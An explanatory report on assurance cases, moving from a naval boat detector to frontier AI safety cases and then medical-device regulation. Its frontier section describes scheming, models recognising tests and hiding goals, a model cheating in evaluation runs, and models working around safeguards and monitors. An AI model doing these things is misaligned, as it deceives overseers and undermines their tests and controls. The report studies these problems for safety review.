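The Navy might make this top claim: "By day, in clear weather or light haze, and in calm or moderate seas, this version of the detector alerts the bridge to at least 95 percent of small boats that come within two kilometers." The table gives an invented case for it. (A real case would also need a claim about false alarms.)

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubts that remain |
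|---|---|---|
| Data: the test images represent the permitted conditions | Weather, light and camera logs for every sortie; labels checked against position records | All the trial boats came from two builders |
| Model: the detector misses fewer than one boat in 20 in each permitted combination of conditions | 59 independent sorties without a miss in each of four combinations | Attackers may approach in ways that nobody staged |
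| Integration: the ship's cameras, computers and displays deliver each alert in time | Trials aboard one destroyer with all its systems running | Other destroyers may mount the cameras differently |
| Monitoring: the crew will learn when conditions leave the permitted range or the detector starts to fail | A visibility sensor; a weekly check with a target boat | Nobody may notice a missed boat that turns out to be harmless |

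The subclaims depend on one another. If the data logs are wrong about the haze, the 59 sorties logged as hazy aren't evidence of how the model performs in haze, and even a perfect model is useless if the display freezes. The top claim covers only what happens up to the alert, so whether the crew then responds correctly belongs in a larger case for the whole ship.

Writing out the doubts lets the team act on each one. It can borrow boats from other builders for some of the sorties, and it can limit the claim to the destroyer it tested until engineers have checked the others. The doubt about attackers can't be fully removed, so the official who approves the detector has to knowingly accept it or rely on another safeguard.

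### How limits on use reduce the testing

Much of the reduction in testing in this case comes from the weather limits. To make the same 95 percent claim for clear weather, haze, rain and fog, by day, at dusk and at night, in three sea states, the Navy would have to test 36 combinations of conditions. At 59 sorties per combination, that is 2,124 sorties, or about 212 days on the range at ten sorties a day. The narrower claim covers four combinations and needs 236 sorties, or 24 days.

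The limits work only if the crew can tell when the ship has left the permitted conditions and then stops relying on the detector. Haze thickens gradually, so the crew may not notice when it passes the limit. A crew that has found the detector useful all afternoon will also be tempted to keep using it at dusk, and an attacker can wait until then to attack.

A human check or a fallback also reduces the testing needed, because the detector can be allowed to fail more often. The table assumes that the Navy wants the whole ship to miss fewer than one attack boat in 1,000. The miss rates for the lookout and the radar are invented.

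| Who or what is watching | Miss rate the detector may have | Runs without a miss | What the saving rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | No saving |
| Detector and a lookout who misses 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 299 | The lookout stays alert and doesn't miss the same boats as the detector |
| Detector, lookout and a radar that misses 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 59 | All three miss boats independently of one another |

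If lookouts come to trust the detector and start missing one boat in three, a detector that misses one in 100 leaves the ship missing one in 300, more than three times the limit. Shared causes of failure can raise the miss rate further. If a very low boat among high waves escapes the camera, the lookout and the radar in 1 percent of attacks, the ship would miss at least one boat in 100, ten times the limit, even though each of the three could still meet its own target. A series of 59 sorties has only about a 45 percent chance of including such an attack.

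Testers could look for these shared failures directly, but they would again need 2,995 runs to show by trials alone that all three miss together less than once in 1,000 attacks. The case has to establish independence some other way. Engineers understand radar better than the learned model. They know that it works in the dark, and they have decades of experience of how waves hide small boats from it. An assurance case can therefore justify fielding the detector on limited tests, as long as people understand the parts that make up for the missing tests better than they understand the detector itself.

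### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed a method for building such a case around a single machine learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each produces evidence and a section of the argument, and a problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For the boat detector, the stages would go roughly like this:

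1. Scoping. The team takes the safety requirements for the whole ship and decides what the detector must contribute. It can ask less of the detector if there is a radar or a lookout, but it must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much.
2. Requirements. The team turns "spot attack boats in time" into something it can measure in the model's output, such as finding any boat at least 20 pixels long within two seconds. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which here means coping with inputs somewhat different from the training data. Experts or simulations then check that a model meeting these requirements really would keep the ship safe.
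3. Data. The team specifies what the images must contain and gathers three separate sets: one for developing the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification that the developers never see. The people who gather the verification set look for realistic ways to make the model fail.
4. Learning. Developers train several candidate models, test them, choose one and keep a log of their reasons. One candidate may be better in haze and another better at long range, so the choice involves a trade-off that reviewers should be able to see.
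5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the chosen model on the hidden data, with at least one check for each requirement. They can also use mathematical proof, although a proof that tiny changes to the pixels won't change the answer says little about rain.
6. Deployment. Engineers connect the model to the ship's cameras and displays, test the whole, record erroneous behavior, and show that the safety requirements still hold in operation.

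The data stage can get large quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems will have gaps in their data. The team has to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

The acceptable level of risk comes from outside AMLAS, and the argument starts from the explicit assumption that the component's requirements are correct. If the Navy was wrong to settle for 95 percent, a team could complete all six stages without discovering the mistake.

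The method also involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, which is similar to the boat detector, and counts 34 items of safety evidence it requires. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from a fixed set of labeled examples, so it suits both detectors much better than a general-purpose chatbot.

### Safety cases for frontier models

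Nobody can list the permitted operating conditions for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. Developers of frontier models argue instead that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't cause one because it behaves well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls these inability, control and alignment arguments.

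Google DeepMind published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims hold, DeepMind doesn't have to prove anything about Gemini's goals.

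Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found the argument about stealth weak. DeepMind had supported it by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and nobody needed any stealth. That was an accident, so it doesn't show that a scheming model could do as much damage without being stealthy, but it does contradict the claim about oversight. (The reviewers' other example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.)

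Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, which was that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

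Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) made a different inability argument. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and was therefore very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

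METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found Anthropic's survey of 16 people inadequate as evidence. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was zero. Five people initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up, four of them lowered their answers and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

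Arguments from safeguards depend on the safeguards covering every route to the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a cyberattack example that claims monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", but records an unresolved doubt about the evidence for that claim. Anthropic had to narrow a similar claim in April 2026, correcting its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to clarify that its red team had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system.

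A larger gap became public in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

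A careful list of every way to reach the model might have revealed this, but more tests of the filters would not have, because the filters were not running on those platforms. AMLAS includes a similar exercise at the scoping stage, when the team describes the system and its environment. Barrett and colleagues made a similar complaint about DeepMind's case.

Anthropic's case about sabotage by Opus 4.6 relies more on behavior. The company argued that training was unlikely to have given the model dangerous goals and that tests had found no sign of any. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards.

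METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide its goals, partly because models can recognize artificial tests. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with 5 for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

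METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence for leaving the model on sale, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release it. Anthropic had planned to publish its sabotage report shortly after the launch, and METR finished its review on March 4. The review therefore came too late to justify this release, though it may have improved the next assurance case.

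### The Nimrod and other objections

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the fire risks.

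The Nimrod safety case was not rushed. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's figures, reported in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised military safety cases in general for being too long, obscurely written, routinely outsourced and prepared with too little input from the people who operated the equipment.

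Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* makes the more serious charge that the Nimrod's safety case gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety. If so, the aircraft might have been safer without one. The same could happen with the boat detector if its engineers spend the month formatting a diagram for the assurance case instead of testing the detector in haze.

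People who write an assurance case also tend to look for evidence that they are right. A program manager who needs the detector approved by spring will notice the 59 successful sorties before noticing that all the boats came from two builders. Frontier developers have the same problem, with more money at stake, because they write the case for releasing their own product.

Numbers can make a weak assurance case look rigorous. The example case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* sets a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it or assessing how confident anyone can be of meeting it. Combining confidence estimates can also mislead, because the result depends on how many subclaims the argument is split into. If a team is 95 percent sure of each of four subclaims and its doubts about them are independent, it can be about 81 percent sure of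 them all. If it splits the same argument into 20 subclaims and again assigns 95 percent to each, the combined figure falls to 36 percent, even though the system is the same.

Counting doubts has a similar flaw. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report the number of defeaters, or doubts about the case, that a team has resolved alongside the total it has found. A team that has resolved five of eight defeaters might search harder and find four more. Its score would then drop to five out of twelve, even though it knew more about the detector.

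None of these measures shows whether assurance cases make systems safer, which is hard to establish. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved safety regulation to a different agency and introduced other new rules. If accidents fell, it would be unclear which change caused the fall. A cleaner test would be to have two groups of reviewers examine the same flawed system, one group using an assurance case and the other using ordinary test reports, and count how many flaws each group found. Until there is good evidence of that sort, the argument for assurance cases rests largely on engineering judgment.

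### Looking for reasons to say no

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter way to build an assurance case, in which each step is deductive as far as possible, meaning that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. This makes hidden assumptions explicit. For example, "The detector found every boat on the range, so it will find boats at sea" is not deductive without the added claim that the boats on the range resemble those at sea, and that claim then needs its own support.

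Whoever writes the case must also search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. A doubt they can't remove stays in the case as a residual doubt, and someone has to accept it before the system goes into use. As a further guard against confirmation bias, reviewers can write a counter-case, the best argument they can make that the claim is false.

Someone writing a counter-case for the boat detector might argue that attackers will come out of the sun's glare, that none of the trial sorties did so, and that glare blinds lookouts as well as cameras. This would undermine the assumption of independence that reduced the required runs from 2,995 to 299. The team could respond by staging trial attacks out of the glare, or by telling crews to rely on radar when the sun is low. It might not have thought of either measure while trying to show that the detector was ready.

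Assurance 2.0 also avoids putting one number on the whole case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses the framework, argues that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence formally. This helped them think, but they did not find the output directly useful, so they reported their judgments in words such as "weak" and "moderate".

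This reduces the false precision but leaves much to judgment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 sets no thresholds, so practitioners must decide how much confidence is enough. A developer in a hurry can still call a serious doubt minor, but the record shows who accepted it, which should make that harder to do casually.

The Nimrod inquiry concluded, with the benefit of hindsight, that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. It did not reject safety cases, but recommended calling them "Risk Cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends that frontier developers borrow more from established safety-critical industries. This would probably help with vague terms such as "severe harm", but the flawed Nimrod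 case also came from an established industry, military aviation.

Better arguments can't make up for every gap in the evidence. Barrett and colleagues argue that when nobody understands how a model works inside, tests of its behavior can't support a high-stakes deployment on their own. A warship can fall back on radar if its camera fails, but developers' safeguards are less well understood than radar, and a capable model might work around them.

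### The cost in reviewers

The review of DeepMind's case is one of the few with a published figure for effort. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months, for a single round of comments. METR gives the dates of its reviews but not the hours spent. A small team took three weeks to review the sabotage report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions in that time. The review of the section on automated research took just over seven weeks.

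Completing a four-person-month review within the 30 days that American testers can get with a new model would take at least four people working full time, with no time for a second round. The illustrative Navy team facing 30 evaluations a year would need ten people working all year to give each one a review of that size. These figures leave out the people who write the assurance cases.

On the other hand, narrowing the claim for the boat detector saved about 188 days on the range. Exchanging those days for four months of reviewers' time is worthwhile if range time is the binding constraint, but not if qualified reviewers are scarcer than range days. The Navy could also have restricted the detector to daylight without writing a formal case, so the saving isn't entirely due to the method. The formal case adds a check on whether the restriction is enough.

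A good assurance case could save more work when the system changes. If engineers move the camera, the diagram shows that they need to review the data and integration evidence but can leave the weekly check with a target boat unchanged. Retraining affects the model evidence, which is the most expensive part, so savings there still depend on showing how far the old results apply to the retrained model.

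Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, so they spent part of their review reconstructing what the system was, how it could cause harm and how serious that harm might be. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. If developers supplied this material from the start, the same number of reviewers could assess more cases.

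There seems to be no public count of people qualified to do this work. Barrett and colleagues' team combined experience in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, and some members were working on their first safety case. A workshop and an experienced leader can therefore bring newcomers in fairly quickly. But members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of the problems on a first reading, so a team of only newcomers would probably miss some.

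Reviewers also need to be free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of both METR reviews but didn't. METR wants to limit the company's control to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to demand an outside review of the August report. According to The Next Web, the trust had not asked for one when the report came out.

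## Have shortages of assessors held back medical devices, cars and other civil AI?

Nobody outside the Pentagon can look up how many military systems are waiting for testers, but civil regulators publish more. In Europe and the United States, a company usually needs permission before it can sell a medical device, so there are records of how many companies applied, how long they waited and what the assessors decided. Most of these records cover medical devices in general, not just those that use AI.

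Civil assessors rarely run trials themselves. The manufacturer tests the device, and the assessor reads the results and decides whether they are good enough.

### Europe's queue for medical devices

In the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body to sell any medical device much riskier than a bandage. A notified body is an organization that an EU country has designated to check that products meet EU law before they are sold. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees. The body audits the manufacturer's procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. For riskier devices, it also examines the technical documentation, including test results.

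The EU passed a stricter medical device regulation in 2017, after a scandal over breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The new rules required more clinical evidence and moved much diagnostic software out of the lowest risk class, in which makers certify their own products. As a result, many machine learning systems now need certification from a notified body.

Every notified body had to qualify again under the new rules, so the supply of assessors shrank while their work grew. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' trade association, lists 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all notified bodies for the European Commission, lists 52 by February 2026. The table shows the study's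 running totals.

| Date | Applications filed | Certificates issued | Certificates as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25% |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31% |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37% |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 53% |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55% |

(The number of applications fell slightly at the end because a few bodies changed how they count.)

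The regulation took effect in May 2021, and devices certified under the old rules could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. With so few new certificates, hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, as long as the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024.

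The gap of nearly 15,000 between applications and certificates is not the number of devices waiting. The applications include 9,724 for changes to existing certificates, as well as those that bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. If we leave out the changes and compare the remaining 23,174 applications with the 9,664 certificates that bodies issued for the first time, the gap is still roughly 13,500, so the queue is probably long however it is counted.

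The backlog of applications seems to have started shrinking. In the year to February 2026, manufacturers filed about 4,400 new applications and certification bodies issued about 5,800 certificates.

### Too few assessors, or unfinished applications?

The shortage of assessors was probably serious in the first years. Eighteen notified bodies could not have recertified Europe's medical devices by 2024. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*, a trade report on the figures for March 2023, said notified bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed.

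Designating more bodies helped less than the totals suggest, because a few large ones do most of the certification. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Bodies as a group now issue certificates about four times as fast as in the year or so before October 2022, but their number has grown by less than half since then, so most of the improvement must have come from bodies hiring, assessors gaining experience, or manufacturers finishing their paperwork.

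By 2026 a shortage of assessors no longer looks like the main cause of delay. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey for December 2025, 48 of 52 bodies were taking new clients. When bodies refuse an application, they seldom give a lack of resources as the reason. It accounts for 30 of the 524 reasons recorded up to February 2026, compared with 131 for incomplete applications and 156 for devices outside the body's area of competence. (Refusals are only about 3 percent of applications, and a busy body can put off a client before there is any application to refuse.)

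Incomplete applications are much more common than refusals. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the submissions they receive are complete. In the December survey, 48 bodies said manufacturers ask to postpone sending their technical documentation, and 20 of those said this happens with more than half of the files. Nearly all of the 48 said the postponements disrupt their schedules. An assessor who has set aside March for a file that arrives in June may be idle in March and overbooked in June. Late files can therefore create a shortage even where there are enough assessors overall.

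IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of results published in August 2025, reports that manufacturers account for an average of 58 percent of certification time and notified bodies for 42 percent. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months from the signed contract to certify a company's procedures, and about four in ten take more than 18 months when they also have to certify a product. In a 16-month certification, the manufacturer would have the file for about 9.3 months and the notified body for 6.7. Halving the notified body's time would shorten the total to 12.6 months, while halving the manufacturer's would shorten it to 11.4.

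These figures all come from notified bodies, which have a reason to blame their clients. Manufacturers might reply that applications are incomplete because the rules are unclear or because different bodies ask for different things. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules, which more assessors would not reduce.

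The extension also removed much of the pressure to finish. In December 2025, 22 of the 52 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all their devices to the new rules. Those devices can stay on sale with evidence that satisfied the older, weaker rules. A new learned system has no old certificate, so its maker has to wait for certification. The surveys don't count AI devices separately, but judging by the figures for all devices, a new diagnostic model could easily be more than a year old before a European hospital can buy it.

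### The AI Act had rules before it had standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Some of these systems are stand-alone, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets access to essential services. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety law, which in the 2024 text included medical devices.

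In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI in regulated products.

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards, common specifications and guidelines before the requirements came into force. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* also lists "support infrastructure", which could include assessors.

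The act requires software that ranks job applicants to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but someone still has to decide how to measure accuracy when nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A technical standard is supposed to turn the legal requirement into steps that a company can follow and an assessor can check. Without one, each notified body could assess the same software differently, and adding more notified bodies would make assessments less consistent.

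A published standard might not solve the problem either. Committees can agree on what a company must document much more easily than on how to show that a model will behave well in untested conditions. If a standard covers only documentation, assessors will be able to start work, but they will still lack a scientific method for showing that a model will behave well in those conditions.

A shortage of assessors may still develop. Many EU countries missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that carry out the act, and a country needs such an authority before it can designate notified bodies. But the makers of most stand-alone systems will be allowed to assess their own products, and the main exception is some biometric systems. Demand for outside assessors should therefore come mostly from regulated products. Notified bodies for these products already exist but may know little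 about machine learning, and their workload will be hard to estimate well until the standards are finished.

During the postponement, companies can sell high-risk systems without meeting these requirements, although other laws still apply, including those on medical devices, data protection and discrimination. Systems already on the market when the requirements start also get a grace period, which gives companies a reason to sell early. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendment clarifies this grace period. In this case, companies fielded systems without the planned assessment because methods were missing, and few if any products were held back.

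### American approvals kept rising

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its own staff to review medical devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorizations of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 96 percent were 510(k) clearances, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Another 40 went through De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest process.

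The pace has risen from about two authorizations a year before 2016 to 135 a year in 2020–2022 and 331 in 2025, the last figure from *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Its total for the end of 2025 was 1,430, so the FDA seems to have authorized about 184 more in the first half of 2026. That is slightly faster than in 2025. (The two studies may have used different versions of the FDA's list.)

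Waiting times have grown only slightly for most devices. The investment bank BTIG found that the average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, seven or eight days longer than a year earlier, as MedTech Dive reported. Premarket approvals slowed from about 402 days to 599, but there were only 23 of them and a few outliers drove the increase. These figures cover all devices, while *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found a median of 134 days for 510(k) applications for AI devices alone up to 2024.

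The FDA also makes its reviews look faster by stopping its clock while it waits for a company to answer questions. Measured this way, the agency decided 99 percent of fiscal 2024's 510(k) applications within the 90-day target, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. With the waits included, the average was 139 days, which missed the 124-day goal the FDA shares with industry. The target therefore gives an overworked reviewer a reason to stop the clock by sending a list of questions on day 60, even if a phone call would have settled them. There is no direct evidence that reviewers do this.

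### Who was cut and who came back

The Trump administration fired more than 1,000 FDA employees in February 2025. The head of the device industry's trade group heard that 230 to 240 of them worked at the device center, according to MedTech Dive. Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts reached staff working on AI and digital health. Within about a week the agency was calling people back, and it planned to rehire around 300 across the FDA, according to Reuters.

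A second round of cuts on April 1 removed 3,500 people from the agency, including about 200 from the device center. Citeline's *Staff Cuts At CDRH Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* found that the cuts mainly affected staff in communications, education, meeting logistics and employee management. Others then retired or resigned. The FDA as a whole lost about 21 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads*.

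The health department would not tell MedTech Dive how many people worked at the device center. But the FDA's report to Congress lists 1,782 employees there who had to record their working hours on September 30, 2025, and none who were exempt. The same report suggests that the cuts barely reduced the number of reviewers that year. The office that evaluates devices used the equivalent of 1,197 full-time staff on the application review program in fiscal 2024 and 1,176 in fiscal 2025, a fall of less than 2 percent. Industry fees paid for more of these staff in 2025 than in 2024, and taxpayers paid for fewer.

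Those are averages over a fiscal year that began months before the cuts, so they understate the loss by year's end. They also count a new reviewer the same as one with 20 years' experience. A former senior official told MedTech Dive that training a new reviewer takes two to three years, and a current reviewer said that several divisions had lost all their team leads to industry. The FDA made 79 of the 83 hires it had promised for the year, but a "hire" can be someone who moved from another job inside the agency.

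By mid-2026 the FDA was trying to recruit more than 2,000 people. MedTech Dive reported that the agency's draft agreement with industry for 2028 to 2032 would require its device center to publish staff numbers twice a year, but would drop the current agreement's specific hiring targets.

Reviewing AI devices takes few people. The average 510(k) review took 104 hours of staff time in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the 331 AI devices authorized in 2025 needed about 34,000 hours, or a year of paid time for 16 or 17 full-time employees. The true number is somewhat higher, because De Novo reviews take much longer and staff also review applications that fail. But because a small group of specialists does a large share of the work, losing five of them could matter more than losing fifty people elsewhere.

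An FDA De Novo review averaged 717 hours, slightly more than the roughly 620 hours six outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case. The FDA completes dozens of these reviews a year, and its reviewers can demand missing documents.

### Did scrutiny get thinner?

On average, reviewers spent about as long on each application as before. Hours per 510(k) fell from 106 to 104 between fiscal 2024 and 2025, though hours per De Novo review rose by about a fifth. Hours are a crude measure, since a newcomer may need 104 hours to do what an expert did in 70.

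Lawyers and consultants who deal with the agency told MedTech Dive that the quality of its reviews had declined. They said companies were getting less detailed letters about problems in their applications, and new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions partway through a review. One company received advice on how to analyze its AI's performance and learned a year later that the agency had changed its expectations. These lawyers and consultants work for the companies under review, so they notice delays and are less likely to complain about lenient reviewers. In at least some of these cases, the new reviewers were stricter.

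Public warnings also fell for a time. MedTech Dive counted two early alerts and one recall notice from the device center in April 2025, just after the layoffs, compared with a usual average of about seven recall notices a month. The center later recovered and posted more recall communications in 2025 than in 2024.

The more important weakness, which predates the cuts, is that the 510(k) process does not generally require a company to test its device on patients in a new study. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public summaries of 717 AI devices authorized up to June 2024. Only 33 (5 percent) had been through prospective testing, in which researchers plan a study and then collect new cases, and 56 (8 percent) had testing that included a human working with the device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled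 Medical Devices* found six randomized trials in the summaries of 691 devices.

Companies may have done studies that the summaries leave out. Doubling the number of reviewers still would not have changed these percentages much, because the reviewers were applying a rule that lets companies test on old scans instead of new patients. Such tests can be good evidence of whether a model finds tumors, but they provide little evidence of whether a tired radiologist will start trusting it too much. Testing the boat detector without sailors had the same weakness.

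### Do untested devices fail more often?

Two studies have compared the evidence behind AI devices with later recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 had been recalled at least once. After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4 in 100 validated devices were recalled, about 10 in 100 of the others would be.

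Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorization until recall or August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled. Devices missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 39 percent higher than devices with published studies. The 95 percent interval ran from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no difference. Their statistical model also pulls weak associations toward zero, which may partly explain why their estimate is smaller than Lee and colleagues'.

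Neither study can show that testing prevents recalls, because a careful company may both test more and build better devices. Recalls also depend on whether anyone notices the fault, so a faulty device that few hospitals use might never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units or because investors push them to launch early, as the researchers suggest. Some of the recalls had nothing to do with the learned model, since the count includes physical and biochemical hazards.

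Lee and colleagues also found that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the difference probably arises because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. On balance, the two studies make it somewhat more likely that better testing before sale would catch some faults, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

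The researchers propose requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Requiring studies would delay devices while companies recruit patients. Expiring clearances would get devices to patients sooner but create more work for the FDA later, when the clearances came up for renewal.

### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains its model may need a new FDA clearance. To avoid this, it can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. The plan specifies which changes the company may make and how it must develop and test each one. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application.

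*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease from scans, used such a plan to update their model. The update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

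This addresses the problem of the illustrative Navy team, whose queue grew out of control because every update needed a full evaluation. If each of the 1,614 authorized devices needed one new 510(k) review a year, the reviews would take about 80 full-time employees. But the FDA judges only the plan and relies on the company to carry it out honestly, and a plan can't cover changes that nobody foresaw. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices it examined from 2024.

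The FDA could reduce its workload more simply by exempting products from review. In April 2026 it rejected a petition to exempt certain software from part of the 510(k) process (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). Its staff shortage has evidently not made it willing to drop every review it could.

### Cars go on sale first

American carmakers don't need government approval to sell a new model. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard tests how well a car's software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a car once it is on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A shortage of NHTSA staff therefore does little to delay most automated cars, but it can leave a dangerous one on the road for longer.

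NHTSA's office for automated driving was already small when the government cut staff in February 2025, and it lost several people in those cuts. According to press reports, the agency as a whole had lost more than a quarter of its workforce by the middle of that year.

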